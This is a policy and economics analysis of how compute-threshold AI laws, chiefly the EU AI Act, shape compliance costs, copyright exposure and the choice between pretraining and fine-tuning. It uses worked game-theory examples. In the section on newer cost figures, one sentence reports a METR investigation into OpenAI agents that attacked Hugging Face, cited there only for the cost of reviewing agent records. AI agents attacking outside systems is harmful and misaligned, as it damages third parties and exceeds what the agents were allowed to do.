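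A company that trims its training run to stay below a threshold is still pretraining, so a cluster of models just below it would be evidence that companies respond to thresholds, but not that they have switched to fine-tuning. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) calls behaviour between lawful avoidance and evasion "avoision". It argues that high compliance costs give companies a reason to escape as much of the AI Act as they can, while heavy penalties give them a reason to keep to its letter. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP lets a company escape some of the Act's obligations without breaking its rules, unless the Commission designates the model anyway.

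### The 2023 estimate

The most detailed public estimate of a pretrainer's compliance costs is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. The Future Society published it in December 2023, before the last round of negotiations, so it predates the Act's final text. The analysis lists no funder. The organisation favoured stricter rules and used the estimate to argue that they would not hinder innovation.

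The analysis priced the European Parliament's draft, which was the most demanding version under discussion. It put compliance at between 0.07% and 1.34% of the total investment in a model. Adding up its components gives the amounts in euros:

| Training compute | Total investment | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €61 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
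| 10^26 FLOP | €1,993 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

Compute rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but the compliance cost rises by only about 70%, so the cost The Future Society described is close to fixed.

For the smallest model, the €0.82 million has three parts. Internal evaluation costs €362,500, which pays five extra staff for three months at San Francisco salaries. This work is assumed to take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute. External evaluation costs about €101,000, assuming that outside experts charge $3,000 a day and that the model has a 10% chance of failing and needing a second evaluation. That chance rises to 90% for a 10^26 model. Documentation and quality management cost €360,000 for models of every size, based on the Commission's 2021 assessment of the Act.

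Some of these cost assumptions err on the high side. Salaries in Europe are much lower, and the five staff are in addition to the testing teams that developers already had. But the analysis leaves out the cost of several duties in the final Act, including protecting the model against theft, reporting incidents and summarising the training data.

The percentages also depend heavily on what the compliance cost is divided by. The Future Society assumed that a developer buys its chips and employs about half of OpenAI's 2022 workforce for a year, which puts staff costs at €41 million even for the smallest model. At Pistillo and Villalobos' estimate of about $100 million for a 10^26 run, the same €1.41 million is about 1.4% of the training cost, twenty times the published share. At the same price per unit of compute, a 10^24 run would cost about $1 million. The final Act normally doesn't require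 the evaluations for such a model, but documentation and quality management would still cost €360,000, more than a third of the training cost.

The amount in euros matters more for the decision than either percentage. If The Future Society's estimate is roughly right, a company planning a 10^25 model would switch to fine-tuning only if pretraining's advantage was worth less than about €1 million to it. Few companies can forecast the value of a €234 million investment that precisely. For a small laboratory planning a 10^24 model, a few hundred thousand euros could plausibly change the choice.

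### Newer figures

Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for the final Act or the EU's code of practice. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) reports the Commission's statement that following the code will reduce the administrative burden, but the Commission gave no figure. Brundage, in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, thought big companies should be able to meet nearly all of the systemic-risk provisions without much trouble. *Red Teaming AI Policy* repeats earlier estimates that bringing an AI system or model into compliance could cost up to €400,000, and that compliance could add up to 17% to development costs. These estimates cover AI products in general, so they don't show how much more a pretrainer pays than a fine-tuner.

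American estimates are also low, even those from critics. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, Rinehart (2025) estimated that the RAISE Act, as then drafted, would take a developer 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At about $100 an hour, the first year would cost $110,000 to $280,000, which is less than 0.3% of the $100 million training cost at which the draft applied. Rinehart got the hours by asking language models to read the bill, so these figures are little better than informed guesses.

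Official estimates aren't much more reliable. *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S*, an earlier exercise with the same method, describes a proposed federal rule that would have made developers of advanced models report every quarter. The government expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three trade associations called that a significant underestimate. The article also cites a 2018 US Government Accountability Office review of such estimates, which found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

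Industry associations give much larger sums, but for a different set of rules. *EU Digital Regulations are Costing U.S. Tech Firms Billions Annually* (2025), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, puts compliance with all EU digital rules at $430 million a year for a large American company. The figure comes from CCIA's own research centre. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost U.S. Companies* (2025) attributes about $1 billion of the $2.2 billion total to the Digital Markets Act and $750 million to the Digital Services Act, and gives no separate figure for the AI Act. A company that runs a large platform pays most of this cost whether it pretrains or fine-tunes, so most of it doesn't affect the choice between them.

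Experience with the Digital Markets Act suggests that advance estimates of compliance costs can be far too low. Truth on the Market's *The Digital Markets Act as an EU Digital Tax* (2025), a critical commentary, quotes a Meta representative who said that the company's costs were "a long way north" of early outside estimates of $10 million to $20 million a year. Meta counted over 11,000 employees involved and close to 600,000 engineering hours, which at $100 an hour comes to about $60 million. The Digital Markets Act made companies redesign products, whereas most duties on AI models involve testing and paperwork, so the AI Act's costs may not exceed estimates by as much.

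Testing may have become more expensive since 2023. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports on an investigation by the evaluation group METR into OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. METR used another OpenAI model to read the records of about 1,200 agents, which took about $400,000 in API credits over six days. OpenAI supplied the credits free. In 2023, The Future Society had allowed about €410,000 for the entire external evaluation of a 10^26 model. An incident investigation differs from a routine evaluation, and the credits probably cost OpenAI less than their list price, but The Future Society's estimate now looks low for an agent that needs close examination.

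Lawmakers are also adding to these costs. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the Illinois measure requires independent audits, which California and New York do not, and makes developers pay part of the cost of running the scheme.

### Delay, disclosure and uncertainty

Delaying a model's release may cost a developer more than staff and testing. Suppose a model will earn €120 million over the year before a better one replaces it. If testing delays its release by two weeks, the developer loses about €4.6 million, several times The Future Society's estimate of the compliance cost for a 10^25 model. But the AI Act doesn't make developers wait for approval, so a developer that tests during training might lose no time.

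Evidence on actual delays is weak. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a survey by ACT, a trade association for small technology companies, in which nearly 60% of EU and UK developers reported launch delays and more than a third reported removing or downgrading features to comply with regulations. The survey covered regulation in general and didn't compare companies that pretrain with those that fine-tune.

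Disclosure can help competitors and also people who want to sue. The UK government notes that copyright holders find it hard to enforce their rights when they can't tell whether a developer used their work. The AI Act requires a summary of training data that makes enforcement easier, so publishing it can increase a provider's exposure to copyright claims. Fine-tuners below the one-third threshold avoid this risk.

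Uncertainty about fines also adds to a provider's expected costs. If a small provider sees a 5% chance of the EU's €15 million maximum fine, its expected loss is €750,000, nearly as much as The Future Society's estimate of the total compliance cost for a small model. A company that could not survive the fine would give the risk more weight than the expected loss implies.

### Copyright liability

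The largest known bill connected with training data came from copyright law, which is older than any AI regulation. Authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading books from two pirate libraries. On 20 July 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved a $1.5 billion settlement (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, four times the $750 statutory minimum for ordinary infringement.

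The settlement is five to fifty times the cost of training Claude 3, released in 2024. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as putting that cost at between $30 million and $300 million. If a company sees a 1% chance of a similar bill, its expected cost is $15 million, far more than any per-model estimate of ordinary compliance.

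Anthropic still faces legal risk after the settlement. The settlement releases it from claims about past copying of the listed books, but not from claims about what its models produce or about its conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that 100 authors and publishers who opted out have sued separately. By early September, law firms had filed two appeals over fees, and a class member had filed a notice of appeal against the settlement itself.

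The $1.5 billion Anthropic settlement is a poor guide to what a careful company would pay in future. The court had earlier held that companies could train on books they had bought legally but not on pirated ones, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Buying one copy of every work on the settlement list would cost less than $10 million, assuming $20 a copy. If other courts take the same view, a company can avoid most of this liability by paying for its books. But if they decide that training itself requires a licence, pretraining could become much more expensive.

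### How far a fine-tuner escapes

Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI Issue Brief* (2026) points out that a company can fine-tune a model without the original training data. The company therefore avoids downloading books for pretraining, the conduct that led to the Anthropic settlement. It is still responsible for any protected work that it copies into its own fine-tuning data, though it usually has far less data to check.

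The open-weight model that a company fine-tunes may also have memorised protected works. *The rare bug is an existential threat* discusses the argument that such a model may itself be an infringing copy, particularly when its developer shares the weights. If courts accepted this, a company could be making a copy when it downloads the model and distributing one when it publishes a fine-tuned version. A customer that fine-tunes through an API would be less exposed because it never receives the weights.

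In 2025, the UK High Court rejected a version of this argument when the photo agency Getty accused Stability AI of infringing copyright by importing and distributing its image model in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*). In December 2025, a judge allowed Getty to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy" (Tobitt, 2025). Getty had dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. A company worried about one country's copyright law may therefore pretrain in another country instead of switching to fine-tuning.

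*Finetuning Activates Verbatim Recall of Copyrighted Books in Large Language Models* found that training a model on an individual author's works can reactivate its memory of books from pretraining and lead it to reproduce their text. A fine-tuner could then face a copyright claim over the output even though it never copied those books.

UK copyright law may burden fine-tuners more than pretrainers. The UK government knows of no frontier model training in British data centres. Developers do most of this training in countries such as the United States, where they argue the law lets them use protected works without a licence. A small British company that wants to fine-tune on copyrighted text without a licence would also have to train abroad, unless an exception applied. The government says this may be harder for small companies than for large American developers, but it wants more evidence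 before drawing a conclusion.

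## What do economic models predict when only the base model is regulated?

While a company weighing its own compliance costs can take the price and quality of the available base models as given, lawmakers have to consider how the developers of those models will respond to the rules. A developer with new duties may improve its model, charge more for it or stop offering it, and each response changes what fine-tuning is worth to other companies. Economists usually study this kind of problem with game theory, in which each player chooses its best action given what it expects the others to do.

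Laufer and colleagues built the most direct model of rules that apply to only one stage of AI development. In their model, a "generalist" builds a base model and a "specialist" fine-tunes it for a particular field. Their best-known result is that a weak rule on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe. Laws that burden pretraining are closer to a rule on the generalist alone. Laufer and colleagues discuss that case more briefly, but their formulas are enough to work it out.

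### How the game works

The game builds on an earlier one without a regulator. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, had a generalist and one or more specialists improve a product in turn and share the revenue. Specialists either improved the base model, sold it without further work or declined to use it. The 2025 version adds minimum safety levels, or floors. In its simplest form, safety is the only quality that matters, and the game has five steps:

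1. The regulator announces a floor for the generalist, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The generalist builds a base model with safety g, or withdraws.
4. The specialist raises safety to s, which cannot be lower than g, or withdraws.
5. The companies sell the product and divide the revenue. If either has withdrawn, both get nothing.

Their payoffs are:

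generalist's payoff = δ × r × s − c × g²

specialist's payoff = (1 − δ) × r × s − d × (s − g)²

Here δ is the generalist's share of revenue, r is the revenue per unit of safety, and c and d set how expensive safety is for each company. The squared terms make each further improvement cost more than the last. The specialist pays only for what it adds to the base model. Safety is an abstract score, and customers pay more for a safer product.

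To solve the game, start with the specialist, which moves last. Adding a little more safety earns it (1 − δ) × r per unit and costs it 2d × (s − g) per unit. Without a floor, it stops where the two are equal:

s − g = (1 − δ) × r / 2d

The base model's safety has dropped out of the right-hand side, so the specialist adds the same amount whatever it starts from. The generalist can count on that addition, and the same reasoning gives its own best choice:

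g = δ × r / 2c

If the regulator sets a floor for the generalist above this level, the generalist rises to the floor, unless that would give it a loss. A floor for the specialist is more complicated. The specialist will meet a floor higher than the level it prefers only if its payoff stays at or above zero, which requires:

g ≥ floor − √((1 − δ) × r × floor / d)

The generalist then compares two plans. It can invest as it would without the rule, or it can invest just enough to keep the specialist from leaving.

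### A floor on the generalist alone

This example uses the formulas from Laufer and colleagues' paper, but the numbers are a new calculation. It assumes that revenue is 1 per unit of safety, both cost coefficients are 0.25, and each company receives half the revenue whatever the regulator does. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5 / (2 × 0.25) = 1 unit of safety, so the product has 2 units of safety and earns 2. Each company receives 1, pays 0.25 for its own work and keeps 0.75.

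Now suppose the regulator requires the base model to have safety of at least 1.2. The specialist still adds 1, so final safety rises to 2.2 and each company receives 1.10. The generalist's costs rise to 0.25 × 1.2² = 0.36, which leaves it 0.74. The specialist's costs stay at 0.25, so it keeps 0.85. Stricter floors widen the gap:

| Floor on the base model | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
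|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.03 | 1.60 |
| 3.0 | No product | 0 | 0 |

The specialist gains because it gets half the revenue from safety work that the law requires the generalist to fund. The generalist loses very little at first, since it was already nearly indifferent to doing slightly more, but its loss grows with the square of the increase. Its payoff reaches zero at a floor of 1 + √3, or about 2.73. Above that floor it withdraws, and the specialist's payoff drops from about 1.62 to zero. A fine-tuner in this position would therefore favour stricter duties on its supplier, up to the level at which the supplier withdraws.

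The generalist withdraws this early partly because it has only one customer. If it sold to two identical specialists on the same terms, it would collect half the revenue from each and pay for the base model once. It would then choose a base safety of 2 without any rule, and would withdraw only if a rule required more than about 4.83. Popular base models have thousands of users, so the one-specialist game probably exaggerates how easily a rule drives them off the market.

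The game also assumes that regulation improves the product in a way customers will pay for. Testing might do that, but a training-data summary or a notice to the European Commission probably wouldn't. If a duty costs the generalist 0.1 and leaves safety at 2, the generalist's payoff falls to 0.65 and the specialist's stays at 0.75. Fine-tuning still becomes more attractive compared with building a base model, but the fine-tuner is no better off.

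### A floor on the specialist alone

If the rule applies to the specialist instead, with the same numbers and a floor of 1.8, safety falls to 1.8. Without the rule, the companies would reach 2. The drop happens because the generalist can now stop investing and leave the specialist to reach 1.8 by itself. That costs the specialist 0.25 × 1.8² = 0.81 against revenue of 0.90, so it still earns 0.09 and stays. The generalist receives 0.90 without investing, which is more than the 0.75 it earned before.

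In this example, every floor between 1.5 and 2 makes the product less safe. Below 1.5, the generalist earns more by investing as before. Above 2, a specialist starting from nothing would lose money, so the generalist has to contribute, but it contributes just enough for the specialist to break even. At a floor of 2.5, the generalist contributes 0.26 and earns 1.23.

Laufer and colleagues call this "backfiring". They prove that for any fixed division of revenue that gives both companies a share, some floor on the specialist below the unregulated level of safety will reduce safety. The range of harmful floors is narrower when the specialist keeps more of the revenue. If it keeps 80% in the worked example, only floors between 1.8 and 2 backfire.

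This result is a warning about regulating only the uses of AI, but it is weak evidence against the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses resemble a minimum standard for the specialist, but the EU also places duties on the base model's developer. The developer would therefore not be free to cut its safety work to nothing, as the generalist does in this model.

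### Floors on both companies, and bargaining over shares

Each company in the game pays the full cost of its own improvement but receives only part of the resulting revenue, so both would gain if both did somewhat more. The specialist can't credibly promise to do more, because once the base model is finished, the specialist earns more by adding only its preferred amount. Regulatory floors on both companies commit the specialist to the larger amount.

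Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any fixed division of revenue that gives both companies a share, slightly higher safety floors on both can raise safety and both companies' payoffs. In their example, with revenue and both cost coefficients set to 1, safety rises from 0.5 to 1 and each company's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. They suggest this may help explain why some AI companies call for regulation.

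In the worked example, a floor of 1.2 on the generalist alone gives it a payoff of 0.74 and the specialist 0.85. Adding a floor of 2.4 for the specialist gives each company 0.84. The specialist loses only 0.01, while the generalist gains 0.10, which more than offsets its extra work. On these numbers, exempting fine-tuners from the law benefits them very little.

So far the shares have been fixed at half. In the paper, the companies bargain over them after learning the rules, and the outcome depends on how they bargain. With the floor of 1.2 on the generalist alone, two standard assumptions give different answers:

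| How the companies set shares | Generalist's share | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 50% | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| To make the lower payoff as high as possible | 53% | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| To make the product of the payoffs as high as possible (Nash bargaining) | 43% | 0.64 | 1.01 |

These figures are also new calculations. The last is surprising because the regulated company, the generalist, ends up with a smaller share. Once the law guarantees the base model's safety, offering the generalist more revenue no longer leads it to add any safety, whereas offering the specialist more still does. The specialist gains from the rule under all three assumptions, but the generalist may gain or lose.

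When a duty only adds cost, bargaining can spread that cost between the generalist and the fine-tuner. If the duty costs the generalist 0.1 and the companies set shares to keep their payoffs equal, the generalist's share rises to 55% and each company loses about 0.05, even though the duty applies only to the generalist.

Regulation can backfire even when the companies bargain over their shares. In the paper's example, the regulator sets a safety floor of 0.49 for the specialist, just below the 0.5 reached without regulation, and the companies choose the division that gives them the most in total. The generalist's share rises from 50% to about 88%, and the specialist earns nothing. Safety falls by only 2%, compared with 10% in the example with fixed shares, so the floor may reduce safety only slightly even when it severely harms the specialist.

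### A model with competing fine-tuners

The backfiring result disappears in a newer and more detailed model. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, has one provider supply a base model to two or more competing firms. The paper's example is a group of travel agencies that want a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot lowers an agency's costs but may also cause accidents, such as giving a customer bad legal advice, and the agency pays for the damage. A firm's cost per unit of output is:

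a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

In this formula, n is the amount of safety data the provider trains the model on, and k is the amount the firm adds. The term a is the firm's costs with a perfectly trained model. The second term is the cost of accidents, which falls as safety data increases. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps a travel agency less than the agency's own data would.

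The provider invests first and then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Tsoy assumes that the firms are identical, that access to the base model never lets one firm drive out the others, and that the regulator enforces its rules perfectly. Tsoy's economic model covers ordinary errors but not catastrophic ones, which limits how far its results apply to the EU's systemic-risk duties or the Californian and New York laws.

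Each firm has a target for total safety, which depends on how much accidents cost it and how expensive safety data is. It adds whatever the provider has left undone:

firm's addition = the larger of 0 and (target − n^ρ)

In the game of Laufer and colleagues, the specialist always adds the same amount, so every improvement to the base model reaches the final product. In Tsoy's model, firms contribute less as the provider contributes more. Suppose that a firm's target is 100 and ρ is 1/2. A provider that trains on 2,500 examples contributes 50, and the firm adds the other 50. If a regulator requires 6,400 examples, the provider contributes 80, the firm adds 20, and the total is still 100. The total rises only when the rule requires more than 10,000 examples. Tsoy proves that a rule on the provider never reduces total safety, but a moderate rule may only move work from the fine-tuners to the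 provider.

In Tsoy's model, a rule on the final product has no effect if it requires less than the firms' own target. If it requires more, the firms make up the difference, and the provider invests at least as much as before. Tsoy says regulation does not backfire because the model treats safety costs, competition and bargaining more realistically. The order of events probably matters too. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies fix their shares before the generalist invests, so a generalist that cuts its safety work keeps its share. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after investing, and gets a lower fee for a less safe model because its customers have more work left to do.

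Strict rules can still end the arrangement. A firm uses the model only if the savings on production exceed the remaining cost of accidents, its own safety spending and the fee. Call the amount left before the fee its surplus. Under a subscription fee, the provider gets a fraction of each firm's surplus that depends on its bargaining power, and it stays in the market if:

number of firms × provider's fraction × surplus per firm ≥ provider's safety spending

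If ten firms each have a surplus of €1 million and the provider gets half of the total, the provider can spend up to €5 million on safety. A stricter rule on the provider may require it to spend more than that. If the stricter rule applies to the final product instead, it shrinks the firms' surplus, and they may refuse to use the model.

Tsoy also considers a law that shifts some liability for accident costs from the firms to the provider. If the total liability stays the same, the provider raises its fees to compensate, and nobody's profits or safety spending change. By the same logic, fine-tuners who are exempt from a duty may still pay for it through the price of the base model. But a provider with many customers can spread a fixed compliance cost across them, while a company that pretrains only for its own use has to bear all of it, so some of the incentive to fine-tune would remain.

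Competition limits how much of its costs a provider can pass on. In an appendix, Tsoy lets the firms use a rival provider or an open-weight model instead. This lowers the provider's fees but not the amount it would choose to invest in safety. With less income to cover the cost of a strict rule, the provider would presumably leave the market sooner.

### Does any published model include the choice to pretrain?

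Neither economic model lets a fine-tuner train its own base model. In one, a specialist that rejects the generalist's terms gets nothing, and in the other, a travel agency that rejects the provider's fee goes back to working without AI. The models can therefore show who gains when a law regulates the base model, but not how many companies would give up pretraining because of the law.

The models do suggest another way such a law could increase fine-tuning. In the fuller version of their game, Laufer and colleagues let both companies invest in performance as well as safety. When it is very expensive for one company to improve both, and only the generalist must meet a minimum safety level, the generalist concentrates on safety and leaves performance to the specialist. More of the performance improvement then happens in fine-tuning, although neither company has switched between pretraining and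 fine-tuning.

No published model seems to include the choice between pretraining a model and fine-tuning an existing one. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* models two competing companies that fine-tune the same provider's model, and treats pretraining at GPT-4's scale, which costs over $100 million, as out of reach for most organisations. It studies competition policy and computing subsidies, not safety duties. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, estimated their model with data from Hugging Face, but developers in that model can only choose among existing base models or use none. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* adds a choice about how open to make the model, but the generalist, which develops the base model, makes that choice.

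Some models do contain a decision to pretrain, but a supplier makes it. In *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), a supplier trains a model only if:

(price − running cost per unit of use) × expected lifetime use ≥ training cost

Expected use is discounted, so later sales count for less. A compliance cost would add to the amount that sales have to recover. With a margin of $1 per million tokens, a model that costs $100 million has to process 100 trillion tokens to pay for itself, and another $1 million in compliance costs would raise that by 1%.

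An appendix to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* comes closer, because it lets a second developer pay a fixed cost to enter the market and compete with the first. The established developer sometimes has to keep its licence fee low to deter the newcomer, but it can charge a monopoly price if the newcomer would stay out anyway. Legal duties on pretraining would presumably raise the cost of entry. If that removed the threat of competition, fine-tuners could pay more for their base model, which would offset some of the advantage the law gives them.

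*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, addresses the choice most directly. It advises officials to ask whether people would use a state-built model, given that three companies held 88% of the market for business access to language models in 2025. It doesn't predict how companies would respond to a rule.

It is simple enough to add the missing choice to the worked example. The following is again a new calculation. Suppose that the specialist can pay a fixed cost to set up its own pretraining, after which it has the same cost coefficients as before and keeps all the revenue. Without a floor, it would add 2 units of safety at each stage and earn 4 − 1 − 1 = 2 before the fixed cost. Fine-tuning the generalist's model earns it 0.75, so it pretrains if the fixed cost is below 1.25. A floor on base models, including its own, changes that limit:

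| Floor on base models | Payoff from fine-tuning | Payoff from pretraining, before the fixed cost | Pretrains if the fixed cost is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| 1.2 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 1.15 |
| 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.00 | 0.75 |
| 2.5 | 1.50 | 1.94 | 0.44 |
| 3.0 | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

A moderate floor pushes companies towards fine-tuning, as critics of these laws expect. But a floor of up to 2 adds no costs for a company that does its own pretraining, because it would have exceeded the floor anyway. Companies switch to fine-tuning because the rule improves the base model they can get from someone else. Any extra compliance cost of pretraining would lower the limit further.

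At a floor of 3, the generalist has withdrawn and the effect reverses. With no base model left to fine-tune, a company with a fixed cost of 1.5, which would have fine-tuned without the rule, now pretrains. A single suitable open-weight model that stayed available could prevent this reversal. To turn these limits into a number of companies, an economist would also need to know how many have fixed costs in each range, and nobody seems to have estimated that.

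## At what point does fine-tuning count as making a new model?

A company can add any amount of training to an existing model, from an hour's work to something close to a second pretraining run, even though economists can model pretraining and fine-tuning as two separate choices. A law that puts lighter duties on fine-tuning has to say when fine-tuning becomes the making of a new model. A high threshold would let companies do a great deal of training under the lighter duties, but lowering it too far would mean regulating thousands of companies that make small changes. Pistillo and Villalobos report that Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone at the end of 2024.

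The European Commission considered a much lower threshold before it settled on the one-third rule. Its draft guidelines of April 2025 proposed about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*, a note by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. A company fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would have reached that threshold after training on about 7 billion tokens. Under the final text, it can use about 5 trillion tokens, roughly 700 times as many, before it becomes a provider.

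### One model counted three ways

Suppose that a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and that the model later receives another 7 × 10^24. The result depends on what the law counts against a threshold of 10^25:

| What the law counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each run separately | 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 | Neither run exceeds 10^25, so nobody has systemic-risk duties |
| Both runs together | 8 × 10^24 + 7 × 10^24 = 1.5 × 10^25 | The model exceeds the threshold by half |
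| The one-third rule, if another company does the further training | 7 ÷ 8 = 87.5% | The second company becomes a provider |

The EU adds the runs together when one company does all the training, so that company would have made a systemic-risk model. If a second company does the further training, it has the basic duties of a provider and probably the systemic-risk duties too, although the final guidelines are unclear about the systemic-risk duties.

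The draft was clearer. It would have made a fine-tuner the provider of a systemic-risk model if its own compute brought the combined total above 10^25 FLOP. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, supported this because it would stop companies from avoiding the threshold by dividing the training between them. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, objected that a small company could cross the threshold with a trivial change. If the base model took 9.99 × 10^24 FLOP, fine-tuning it with 2 × 10^22 FLOP, 0.2% as much, would be enough. The submission also warned that companies might skip minor safety fixes to avoid the duties.

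The Commission left this rule out of the final text, so a company that stays just under a third avoids the systemic-risk duties no matter how large the total is.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left a wider gap. If a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations were fine-tuned with another 7 × 10^25, the total would be well above the bill's threshold of 10^26. But on Pistillo and Villalobos' reading, the fine-tuning would not have counted, because the original model was below the threshold.

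### Is a third the right fraction?

The European Commission expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly and to involve a lot of new data. That is a reason to have a threshold, but the guidelines cite no measurements showing that it should be a third rather than a fifth or a half.

The rule's main merit is that a company can tell before training begins whether it will apply. It also exempts nearly all fine-tuners. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that they become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

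The main weakness of a relative threshold is that it allows more training on more powerful models. A company that plans to add 3 × 10^24 FLOP becomes a provider if the base model took 8 × 10^24, but not if it took 1.2 × 10^25, because the addition is then only 25% of the original compute. The company can avoid a provider's duties by choosing the base model that the law presumes to be more dangerous. SB 1047 instead set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model, which is 30% of the original compute for a model at 10^26 but only 3% for one at 10^27.

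Reinforcement learning could bring more companies near the one-third threshold. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that training after pretraining may have accounted for 40% of the compute behind OpenAI's o1. If pretraining made up the rest, the later training used two-thirds as much compute as pretraining, twice the threshold. OpenAI was training its own model, but other companies now do heavy reinforcement learning on models developed by others, as Cursor has done for its Composer coding models.

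It is unclear how much reinforcement learning compute counts. For a base model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". Much of the compute in reinforcement learning is used to generate attempts, which doesn't itself change the weights. Suppose the 7 × 10^24 FLOP in the example was reinforcement learning and 70% of it was used to generate attempts. On a literal reading, only 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP would count. That is 26% of the original compute, so the second company would not be a provider after all.

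The Commission must also rely on companies' own figures. It accepts estimates within 30%, so a company that really used 40% of the original compute could report 31% in good faith. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that no existing regime has an independent technical way to check reported compute, or to detect companies that avoid a threshold by fine-tuning or distilling. In a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) discuss comparing different estimates of the same run, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

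Several companies could also divide the fine-tuning. If three companies in turn each added 30% of the original compute, they would add 90% in total, but the guidelines don't specify whether the third company has to count the other two's compute. A developer can't avoid counting fine-tuning by hiring a contractor to do it, because the Commission treats work done on the developer's behalf as the developer's own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out that the guidelines also lack something more basic, a clear definition of an AI model, so it's uncertain whether the law covers some modified models.

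### Small changes to a developer's own model

The draft guidelines also used a one-third test to decide when an original developer's update to its own model created a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, reports that the final test applies only to anyone else who modifies the model. The original developer has to update its documentation instead.

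The industry submission objected to a similar difference in the draft. Developers would have had to update their public summary of training data for every new version of a model, however small the change, while an outsider who made the same change would not. The submission argued that this could discourage safety improvements and force developers to reveal sensitive information. It called for updates only when a change was large enough to create a distinct model.

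Under the final guidelines, the template for the summary determines when developers must update it, but the general difference remains. A developer that adds 1% more training to its own model must keep its documents up to date, while an outsider that does the same has no duties as a model provider. The extra work is probably small, because the developer only needs to amend existing documents. The difference may give developers a slight reason to leave specialised fine-tuning to their customers. It gives them little reason to fine-tune instead of pretraining, since a new model needs documents as well.

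### The 15% proposal

Pistillo and Villalobos propose a lower cutoff, 15% of the original compute, for deciding whether fine-tuning compute counts towards a threshold. It would not determine whether a fine-tuner becomes a provider. They designed it for a US executive order, since revoked, that required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations but didn't say whether fine-tuning counted. Fine-tuning that exceeded the cutoff would count, whether it was done in one run or several. Regulators would ignore smaller amounts because they could not track them all.

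The 15% comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments of 2022, which measured how a model's loss, or prediction error, falls as training compute grows. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest increase in compute that produces a detectable improvement. The loss varied by about 1% by chance, so they required a fall of 2% to be 95% confident that the improvement was real. They assumed that loss falls in proportion to compute^(−0.15), which gives:

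compute needed = 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the original

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%. By the same formula, the EU's one-third threshold corresponds to a fall in loss of about 4.2%, so fine-tuning could detectably improve a model long before the fine-tuner became a provider.

The figure is less precise than it looks. It comes from pretraining runs, in which developers can increase a model's size and its data together, whereas a fine-tuner usually keeps the size fixed and chooses specialized data. The formula also assumes that more training could reduce the loss to zero. The Chinchilla results include a minimum loss that training cannot get below, so a real 2% improvement would take more than 14.4% extra compute. A small fall in average loss also may not give the model a new ability.

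Other evidence shows that much less compute can be enough. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a method that greatly improved a model's performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pretraining compute. They also compare three families of fine-tuned models with their base models, and fine-tuning used less than 10% of the pretraining compute in all three. They argue that such gains are mostly narrow and that fine-tuning seldom changes general ability. That may justify ignoring small fine-tuning jobs when the law is concerned with general ability, but a narrow gain could still matter in an area such as finding software vulnerabilities.

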